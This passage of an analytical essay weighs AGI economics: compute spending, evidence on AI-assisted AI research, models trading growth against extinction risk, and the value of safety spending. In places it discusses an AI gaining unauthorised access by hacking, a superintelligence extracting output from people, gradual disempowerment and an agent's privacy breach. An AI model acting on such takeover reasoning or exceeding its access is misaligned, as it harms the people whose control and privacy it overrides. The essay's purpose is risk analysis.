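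The distinction is useful because it draws attention to decisions that people make, such as whether an agent may spend money or change its own monitoring. But customers put pressure on those decisions. An agent that can book, pay and edit files is worth more than one that can only advise, so firms have more reason to give AI power as it becomes more useful. Some capabilities also produce power directly. For example, an AI that can break into well-protected systems can get access that no one gave it.

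Besides permissions, Kapoor and colleagues want much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb damage when other defences fail. They treat the alignment of AI systems as one defence among many. Resilience is also the natural answer to Jones's asymmetry. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records loses far less when a person or a machine takes down its software.

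## How today's gains affect when and how AGI arrives

The money that customers and investors put into current AI also pays for much of the work towards AGI, so today's gains may bring AGI sooner. Those gains may also change the world it arrives in, by making people richer and perhaps more careful, or by making companies and governments less dependent on human workers.

### From sales to stronger models

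AI companies build stronger models largely by using more computing power. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles only about every two years, so companies must have got most of the extra computing by buying more chips and running them for longer. That takes more money each year, and investors have so far supplied it. Private investment in AI grew from $5 billion in 2013 to $150 billion in 2024, according to figures cited by Thompson (2026) in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Most of those investors presumably expect revenue from customers to repay them eventually.

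Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Before July its guidance was $190 billion. One training run for a leading model can cost up to $400 million, according to an analyst's estimate in Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. Alphabet's budget would pay for about 500 such runs, so the final training run is a small part of the bill, and far more must go on the data centres that serve customers and the experiments that come before a run.

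How much AI sales matter depends on the company. Google earns most of its profit from its search engine, so it could keep pursuing AGI for years even if its AI products earned little. It might choose to do so, since Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, calls AGI the laboratory's guiding ambition and says that "being at the frontier is priority zero". OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund their work, so they need either customers or investors who believe in future customers.

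Sales also influence what the models become good at. Customers are eager to buy coding agents, so companies work to improve them. Writing code is a large part of AI research, which makes coding agents one of the products most likely to help build AGI. The same revenue from translation or customer support would probably bring AGI forward less.

### Does AI speed up AI research yet?

The best public evidence on this last step comes from Google, but people at the company have described it very differently. In October 2026, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was starting to enter recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, and that Gemini models were already helping to create the next version. That same week, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model Brin was promoting, concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration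 of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process from having an idea to finishing a better model.

An article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures behind DeepMind's conclusion that self-improving AI had not produced a speed-up. AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, but people still had to edit about 88 percent of changes and reviewed all of them before release. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong. Argon could do only about half the tasks in an internal test. DeepMind's conclusion also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, a small but well-informed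 group.

DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 points a month before. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it could be noise. If it were real, progress would be about 30 percent faster, and a model that was ten years away would arrive in under eight. A few months of data can't distinguish a change of that size from no change, so the result doesn't rule out an acceleration.

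Argon scored above the earlier trend. DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI. If that is right, Argon's score suggests that more spending produces better models, but gives little reason to think that AI is now improving itself.

At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had contributed to Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not quantify the effect or fully describe the training process. Google had released more models since October, so the effect may have changed in those six weeks. But the safety report and Kavukcuoglu's account may each have been shaped by incentives. Reporting a large acceleration in a safety report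 would have raised awkward questions about whether to release the model, and the head of a lab that has just caught up with its rivals has good reason to make its progress sound self-sustaining.

The two accounts are compatible if weak links, such as deciding which experiment to run, still hold back the process as a whole. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement, said the process speeds up when the team that refines a trained model starts asking for time on Argon rather than for raw chips. That shift in requests is a real change in how researchers work, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

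Forecasts of recursive self-improvement vary widely. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin in three to 12 months, or sooner if governments didn't intervene. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. He thinks *r*, the return to AI research effort, is far below 1, though he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 workshop, describes a similar split between observers who saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and others who saw ordinary software tools.

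Today's revenue could bring AGI forward even if Naam is right to doubt an explosion. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still adds something to each year's progress, and computing power adds more.

### What a fall in investment would do

Nobody knows how much computing AGI would need. If it needed a thousand times more than today's largest training runs use, that would be about ten doublings, which would take four to five years at the pace of 2010 to 2024. If spending stopped growing and companies could rely only on better chips, ten doublings would take about 20 years. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers also find ways to get more out of the same chips, though they find many of these ways through experiments that need chips too.

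Current AI would be affected less, because the models companies have already trained would keep working. GDP growth would slow, since building data centres accounts for a good deal of it. Owners of half-empty data centres might cut their prices, which would help hospitals and small software firms, much as the fibre-optic cable that companies laid in the 1990s boom later made internet traffic cheap. But any lab that sells below cost to win customers would have to charge more or close.

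A crash would therefore do some harm to the present economy and might delay AGI by a lot. It would also leave fewer competitors, since Google could probably keep training large models but some of its rivals couldn't. Google might then feel less pressure to rush, or it might just gain more power over how AGI turns out.

### How wealth could make the world safer

The effects described so far mean that more growth today brings AGI sooner, but that is not necessarily bad, even for someone who fears AGI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe, an argument they revised in Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025). They write about technology in general, but the argument bears directly on AI.

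They begin with dangers that come from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Each year carries some chance of catastrophe, and

chance of surviving for good = *e*^(−*X*)

where *X* is the sum of all the yearly risks. Suppose the world has to get through a dangerous stretch of technology that takes 100 years, at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and is safe afterwards. Then *X* is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90.5 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stretch takes 50 years, *X* is 0.05 and the chance is 95.1 percent. Standing still would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would go on forever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

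This works only if society eventually reaches safety. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are hopeful because they see safety as a luxury. As a society gets richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it becomes less willing to take risks for growth. They therefore expect a Kuznets curve, in which risk first rises with development and then falls, as economists have argued pollution does.

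In the model, a planner chooses how much of what society could consume it actually consumes. Write *A* for the level of technology and *x* for the share consumed. The rest goes on safety, which includes the output people forgo by banning dangerous processes. Then

yearly risk = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

where α measures how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances and β how much a sacrifice reduces the danger. Even if technology always adds to the danger, the planner can offset it by lowering *x*, provided that β is greater than α. In that case a society that held its consumption constant and spent all of its growth on safety could reduce the risk every year.

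Whether the planner does enough depends on utility curvature, γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. At γ = 1.5, someone whose income doubles values an extra dollar about a third as much as before.

The planner balances the benefit of consuming 1 percent more against the harm from the extra risk, which depends on the yearly risk multiplied by the value of the whole future. If γ is above 1, the benefit of another 1 percent keeps shrinking while the value of the future levels off, so the yearly risk must keep shrinking too, and it shrinks fast enough for *X* to stay finite. If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the planner tolerates a constant yearly risk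 forever and catastrophe eventually happens. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls, but too slowly to prevent catastrophe. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, most estimates put γ above 1.

Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses γ = 1.5, growth of 2 percent and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year. In the simulation, the risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from here on is 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise that chance to about 65.7 percent.

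The benefit of speed in this example is small for a jump as large as ten years. Even with the best policy the planner can make, a 35 percent chance of catastrophe remains.

At the model's long-run rates, possible consumption grows by 2 percent a year, but the planner lets actual consumption grow by only 0.8 percent. After a century at these rates, people would consume about 30 percent of what they could and give up the rest for safety. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but even a thousand times as much would be only about 0.1 percent of world output. Such low spending doesn't refute the model, since its planner sacrifices nothing for the first hundred years, but people's behaviour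 would have to change greatly to match the planner's later choices.

### Where the case for growth breaks down

The result assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Civilisation may survive if technology grows slowly enough, but if growth speeds up and the timetable stays the same, the yearly risks add up without limit and survival becomes impossible. People who worry about AGI usually have something like this in mind. Revenue from coding agents pays for more capable models, but it isn't obvious that it speeds up research on controlling them by as much.

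Introducing a technology can also be dangerous in itself. A lab that trains a new kind of AI takes a one-time risk, whatever happens in the following years. In the simplest case, doing the world's risky experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so the total risk doesn't change. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before the next, the total risk doubles.

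Good policy can shift this balance back in favour of speed, since a faster pace gives a planner more reason to take precautions. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates this effect, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments. That is true of testing wastewater for new viruses, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. For AGI, the closest equivalent to wastewater testing might be a method of detecting deception that works on any model, while investigating each model separately would be like buying equipment for each laboratory.

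The revised version takes more account of this. According to its abstract, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and below that rate there is no conflict between consumption and safety. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the danger of introducing technologies too quickly can make that rate finite, although it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The blogger at 2PM goes too far in taking the paper to show that caution should mean steering technology and never slowing it. If growth is faster than the risk-minimising rate, slowing down would reduce risk, and nobody has estimated that rate for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say explicitly that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth helps in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

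Another weakness is that the model has one planner who weighs everyone's interests. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, raised this when Aschenbrenner posted an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on an internet forum. In reality, competing companies and countries make the decisions about dangerous technology, and they have the same reason as the firms in Pinter's model to ignore the risk they add for everyone else. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the effect of wealth on safety likewise disappears if people can't coordinate. The effect can also fail if an advanced AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is adding to the risk.

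According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version treated consumption as the source of danger, when technology is more plausibly the source of the worst risks. The 2024 model partly addresses this by making technology itself dangerous, but it still assumes that sacrificing consumption is an effective way to reduce the danger. That is true of pandemic monitoring, where money buys sensors and laboratories, but with AGI, it may be that nobody knows what to spend the money on.

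Timing may matter more than any of these. In the model, people get richer first and become careful as a result, but Kokotajlo's point of no return could come before the wealth does. The small gains from today's AI won't have changed anyone's willingness to pay for safety. If AGI is five years away, the wealth will arrive at about the same time as the danger or after it. The argument is much stronger if AGI is 50 years away.

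O'Neill and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think that developing AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth makes catastrophe more likely, because competition, profit and speed conflict with safety. They would cap resource use and favour AI tools over AI agents. Their claim that such an economy amounts to training AI to pursue growth is weak, since nobody trains models to raise GDP. Their point about incentives is better and fits the coding agents above. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's objection to stagnation applies to their proposal, because a world that stopped growing would still have nuclear weapons.

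### How useful AI could leave people with less power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is one reason institutions serve people, even when their leaders would rather not. If AI can do the work more cheaply, companies gain by replacing staff and governments gain by automating their offices, and each such step makes the institution a little less dependent on people.

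Taxes are the clearest example. Governments in rich countries raise most of their money from what people earn and spend, so they benefit financially when citizens are healthy, educated and employed. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would benefit much less from this and would have a strong interest in keeping those companies happy. Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture, where AI could come to produce much of what people read, watch and talk to. These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need staff can press for laws that suit them, and citizens whose work is no longer needed have less power to oppose those laws.

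Kulveit and colleagues discuss earlier, related ideas. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about evolutionary pressure slowly eroding human values, and he later described a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it, a "Disneyland with no children". Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed that many smaller AI harms could weaken society until one event causes it to collapse.

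In this account, the economic gains cause the harm, and nobody has to make a mistake or intend any damage. Measured productivity rises each time AI replaces human workers. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain, would be a success as measured by GDP but also an early stage of disempowerment.

One reply is that people can have influence without working. Politicians court pensioners because they vote, and people may own shares in the companies that replace them. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil and remains democratic. But pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's labour, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Many governments that grew rich on oil without strong institutions have been much less accountable to their citizens. If the comparison with oil holds, countries would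 need to settle voting rights, ownership and taxation while workers still have leverage.

Another reply is that weak links raise the pay of people who do the work AI can't, as they do in the same scenario. Nurses and electricians could have more bargaining power in 2035 than they do now. That advantage would last only until robots can do their jobs, which might take several decades.

Thompson makes the boldest counterargument, since he grants that a superintelligent AI exists, cares nothing for people and wants their resources. He borrows from theories of how rulers treat their subjects. If several such AIs compete, people can move to the one that takes least. If there is only one, it still benefits from what people produce later, so a patient AI takes some of their output and leaves them enough to keep producing. For example, an AI might be able to seize 100 units of output now and ruin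 everyone, or take 30 a year indefinitely. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the yearly 30 is worth about 600 now, so it has no reason to ruin anyone. Even an AI with no long-term stake might pay people in advance, because it can't steal goods they haven't yet made. On his account, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

Thompson's argument usefully corrects the assumption that a powerful, indifferent AI must destroy everyone, but it depends on people producing something the AI wants. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the case where they don't. If people produce 30 units a year on land and electricity that machines could use to produce 300, a patient AI has a reason to take the land. People are also badly off in some of Thompson's cases, since living under a rational autocrat could itself count as a permanent loss of humanity's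 prospects.

The best reason for optimism is probably time, because people have a chance to notice a slow change. Nothing in the process prevents a country from taxing AI profits or reserving decisions for elected officials. But rivals that automate faster may gain an advantage, and the people with the most reason to object will be losing influence at the same time. That loss of influence also weakens the argument that wealth brings safety, because a rich society spends more on protecting its people only while they control the spending.

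### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Some critics think AGI takes up too much of our limited attention. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. They accept that AI carries long-term risks, but argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable turn a political choice about which systems to build into a technical problem about how to control them. They also object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an immense number of future people, because discrimination or the loss of a basic right can never outweigh the result.

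Loi and colleagues add that a focus on extinction risk suits AI companies. They argue that companies keep their profits if superintelligence stays controllable, and that profits no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore support research on extinction at little cost, whereas rules on data, energy or working conditions would cost it money now. As evidence of influence, they cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

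The evidence shows that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that anyone working on present harms lost either. Alphabet's AI spending in 2026 alone is about 600 times that $336 million, so the commercial race seems more likely than safety researchers to draw society's attention away from present harms. The argument that these worries are convenient for AI companies is also less persuasive where they lead to laws that would restrict the companies' most valuable work. The ixbt.com article reports that in September 2026 the US representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, and that OpenAI had asked the United States to lead the development of global standards.

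Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

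This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, Loi and colleagues' main targets. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to alignment research can't give the same money to a project on biased hiring software. A few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

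Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have long argued that the division into near-term and long-term camps is a mistake. In its summary of their case, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk emphasizes the connections between the two. The Medicare breach by an OpenAI agent is a good example, since it was a privacy problem for patients and a control problem for safety researchers. A law requiring companies to report such incidents promptly would help both, and so would giving outside inspectors access to the models.

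Loi and colleagues suggest a connection in the other direction. Violations of rights can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy coordinates too badly to respond to a catastrophe. They admit that this would need empirical research. It is still plausible, because the argument that wealth makes the world safer depends on governments being able to act on what their citizens want.

Some choices still favour one concern over the other. A ban on self-improving AI would not help a person whom a faulty model has refused a loan. A right to appeal could help that person but would not slow an intelligence explosion. A regulator with 20 engineers also has to divide them between testing models for hacking ability and checking the lending software.

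## How much extinction risk an economic gain is worth

Governments put a price on the risk of death to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, which economists call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

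Economists have extended the same reasoning to extinction, a far bigger risk than any road agency deals with. For any economic gain, it gives a break-even risk, which is the probability of extinction that would exactly offset the gain.

### Running a risky AI for a few years

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can switch an advanced AI on and off. While the AI is on, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, but each year also carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Once people switch it off, they keep the consumption they have reached. If *g* is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and *T* the number of years the AI runs, then

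consumption = today's consumption × *e*^(*gT*)

chance of survival = *e*^(−δ*T*)

One more year of AI makes people richer by a fraction *g* and costs them a chance δ of losing everything they get from being alive. People should therefore keep the AI on until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g* ÷ δ

Jones puts the left-hand side at about 6 for the United States today. He spreads a $10 million value of life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides that by average consumption of about $40,000. Data for 2023 give a similar figure of 5.9, using consumption per person of $56,000 and the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million value of life, spread over the same 40 years.

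With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 10. Since 10 is more than 6, it is worth switching the AI on and running it until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side is 5, and the society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody could tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent risk in advance, so we can't use the model to decide whether to build such an AI. It is more useful for showing what the decision depends on.

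How much extinction risk an economic gain is worth depends most on the yearly risk, then on utility curvature (γ), which is how quickly extra consumption loses value. These are Jones's results for the 1 percent risk.

| Utility curvature (γ) | Years with the AI on | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
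| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If their coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, they should stop using the AI after four and a half years.

The table overstates the case for AI, because the model assumes that the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off. In a forum post, Tom Houlden (2024) changed the model so that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and the risk arrives gradually. With nearly log utility, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent. With a γ of 2 or 3, people should never switch it on. Ordinary growth makes AI less attractive because people become richer without it, so AI adds less, and because they have a richer future to lose. The effect is smaller if AI raises growth to 30 percent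 a year, since 2 percent growth is small by comparison.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Curvature matters so much because of the ceiling that wellbeing approaches when γ is above 1. Take average American consumption today as 1 and set the value of being dead at 0. With γ at 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, the value of a year lived at consumption *c* is

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1 ÷ *c*

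Today that is 6. Someone who consumes twice as much gets 6.5, someone who consumes ten times as much gets 6.9, and nobody can get more than 7. Even unlimited consumption would therefore raise the average American's utility by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. With log utility the formula is 6 + ln(*c*), which gives 8.3 at ten times today's consumption and has no upper limit.

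The idea behind a ceiling on utility is ordinary. In slides from 2025, Jones observes that people need more years to enjoy the things they have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

Jones also studied a one-time decision, in which people either adopt AI for good or never do, and all the extinction risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. Jones discounts future wellbeing by another 1 percent a year after allowing for births. With γ at 2, adding up *u*(*c*) over all future years gives

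value of the future = 7 ÷ *D* − 1 ÷ (*D* + growth rate)

where *D* is the discount rate plus the death rate, here 2 percent. The future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10 percent growth. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival times 341.7 equals 325, which means a 4.9 percent risk of extinction. If AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, the future would be worth 350 and the break-even risk would be 7.1 percent.

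| Utility curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10 percent growth. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024) that growth of 10 percent "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would soon be as rich as Bill Gates. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust log utility (γ = 1) for questions of this size. At 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner used, the same method gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption.

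One reply is that the ceiling might rise. Houlden mentions Trammell's point that someone with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because antibiotics now exist. AGI would presumably invent new goods too. If these raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the break-even risk for infinite consumption would go from 7 percent to about 19 percent. Nobody knows how to estimate such a rise, though it can matter more than the difference between 10 percent growth and infinite growth.

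The formula also can't apply to everyone. Below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, it implies that life is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and clearly don't see their lives that way. Where the formula is sensible, it shows a real conflict of interest between poorer and richer people. In the on-off model with a γ of 2, a person who consumes half the American average should want the AI to run for more than 11 years, which carries an 11 percent risk of extinction, while a person who consumes twice the average should not want it switched on at all.

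### Longer lives change the answer

The largest numbers in the table come from medicine. Halving the death rate doubles the average lifespan to 200 years, and with a γ of 2 it raises the break-even risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The ceiling on gains from consumption doesn't apply to extra years, because a second century of life is worth about as much per year as the first. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units".

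Most of that 29 percent comes from the lower death rate. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the break-even risk would still be about 26 percent. By the same formula, cutting the death rate by only a tenth, from 1 percent a year to 0.9 percent, would justify a 5.2 percent risk of extinction, slightly more than 10 percent growth forever would justify.

So someone who thinks AGI is worth a sizeable risk should probably base the argument on cancer and heart disease rather than GDP. But the argument also depends on how soon the medical benefits arrive and how much medicine would improve without AGI. In the model, the death rate halves on the day people adopt AI, whereas clinical trials take years, and people who die in the meantime gain nothing. The model also assumes that medicine stands still without AGI. If better versions of today's tools could cut the death rate to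 0.75 percent without AGI, then an AGI that brought it down to 0.5 percent and raised growth to 10 percent would justify a risk of about 18 percent, which is still large but well below 29 percent.

### A price in risk for the gains of the 2030 scenarios

AI makes GDP in 2030 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher in the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Neither they nor Jones, who is one of them, work out how much extinction risk those gains would be worth. It takes only a few lines with his utility function, if one pretends that each GDP gain is a permanent rise in everybody's consumption. For the extreme scenario,

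*u*(1.324) = 7 − 1 ÷ 1.324 = 6.245

break-even risk = 1 − 6 ÷ 6.245 = 3.9 percent

| Gain in consumption | Break-even risk if consumption would otherwise stay constant | Break-even risk if it would otherwise grow 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (modest) | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| 8.3% (substantial) | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 32.4% (extreme) | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Infinite | 14.3% | 7.1% |

A 1.6 percent rise in consumption would justify a 1-in-400 chance of extinction. That is roughly the average American's risk of dying from Covid, and worldwide it amounts to about 21 million expected deaths. This figure, which many people find shockingly high, follows directly from the value of life that American agencies use. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, then 1.6 percent of a year's consumption is worth about 0.27 percent of a year of life, or roughly 1 in 400.

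The curvature parameter γ, which largely determined Jones's results, barely matters here. As γ rises from 1 to 3, the break-even risk stays at 0.26 percent in the modest scenario and falls from 4.5 to 3.5 percent in the extreme one. For gains of the size that AI might deliver by 2030, the break-even risk depends almost entirely on the value of life. People argue about γ because of what it implies for enormous gains.

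The right-hand column is more realistic because the economy would keep growing without AI. Its break-even risks are roughly half those in the other column. Accounting for distribution would lower them further for many people. In the extreme scenario, a cognitive worker who lived on pay alone would be worse off even if the AI were perfectly safe, so no risk would be worth taking for that person. Health gains would raise the break-even risks and could easily matter more than all of this. If AI added a third to GDP and also cut the death rate by a tenth, most of the value would come from the lower death rate.

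Estimates of the risk are often higher than these figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median is above every break-even risk in the first three rows of the table. The audience at a Harvard event gave about 50 percent, but people who attend a talk on extinction by AI are not a random sample.

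The gains in those rows can still be worth having, because the survey asked about the risk from all future advances in AI, and most of what firms do with today's models adds little or nothing to that risk. A break-even risk should be compared with the extra risk that comes with a particular gain. If a hospital can use an existing model to draft its letters without bringing AGI any closer, the extra risk is close to zero and the letters are simply a benefit. If its subscription helps pay for the next generation of models, some small part of the risk should be counted against that benefit, but nobody has a good way to work out how much.

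The researchers' question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Jones's method counts these as no loss as long as consumption doesn't fall, because its only inputs are consumption and survival.

### What to spend on lowering the risk

Society can accept a risk, refuse it, or pay to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer.

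Jones starts from Covid, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in reduced activity to limit that risk, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because nobody showed that 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison also slightly overstates the case for AI spending, because people stayed at home in 2020 partly to protect themselves from a disease they could see killing their neighbours.

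At a value of $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. That is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000), or about 12 percent of GDP a year if spread over ten years. This is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Spending may remove only part of the risk, in which case it would be worth less.

Jones assumes in his main case that AI poses a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, that half of this risk cannot be prevented, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade, which would lower it from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent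 of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

Jones's main simulations count only people alive now and consider risks of up to 2 percent. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the average to 18.4 percent. Counting only people alive now but allowing risks of up to 10 percent gives an average of 20.7 percent.

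These figures are hard to reconcile with the value of life they are based on. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The gap seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, where income covers ten years but the value of life is 180 times one year's consumption. If both were measured in annual terms, the first dollar spent in the main case would return only about 40 cents, and optimal spending would be zero. With a 5 percent risk, the researchers' median, the same correction gives optimal spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year. The abstract of the published chapter repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP can be justified in most cases.

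That conclusion may well be right anyway, because the main case is pessimistic about what the first few billion dollars could do. It assumes that spending 1 percent of GDP for a decade would remove only about 7 percent of the preventable risk. This work gets very little money now, so some of the best projects are probably still unfunded. We can also ask, without relying on the model, how much a given sum would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worth the money. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs each American about $8,500, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.915 percent. A programme of $1 billion a year for ten years would need to lower it by only about three in a million.

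Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the second test supports him well. His figure of at least $310 billion a year needs stronger assumptions about the size of the risk or how effective the spending would be. Researchers quite possibly couldn't put $310 billion a year to good use, at least at first.

He also expects AI companies to keep racing even if all of them would prefer to slow down, since each can tell itself that it is safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would also make the race a little more expensive, though a country that imposed it alone would give other countries some advantage.

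### Adopting AI gradually and learning on the way

In Jones's one-time gamble, people have to decide before they know anything. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what changes if society can adopt a technology one industry at a time and watch what happens. In their model, the new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, each industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back, and the harm is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

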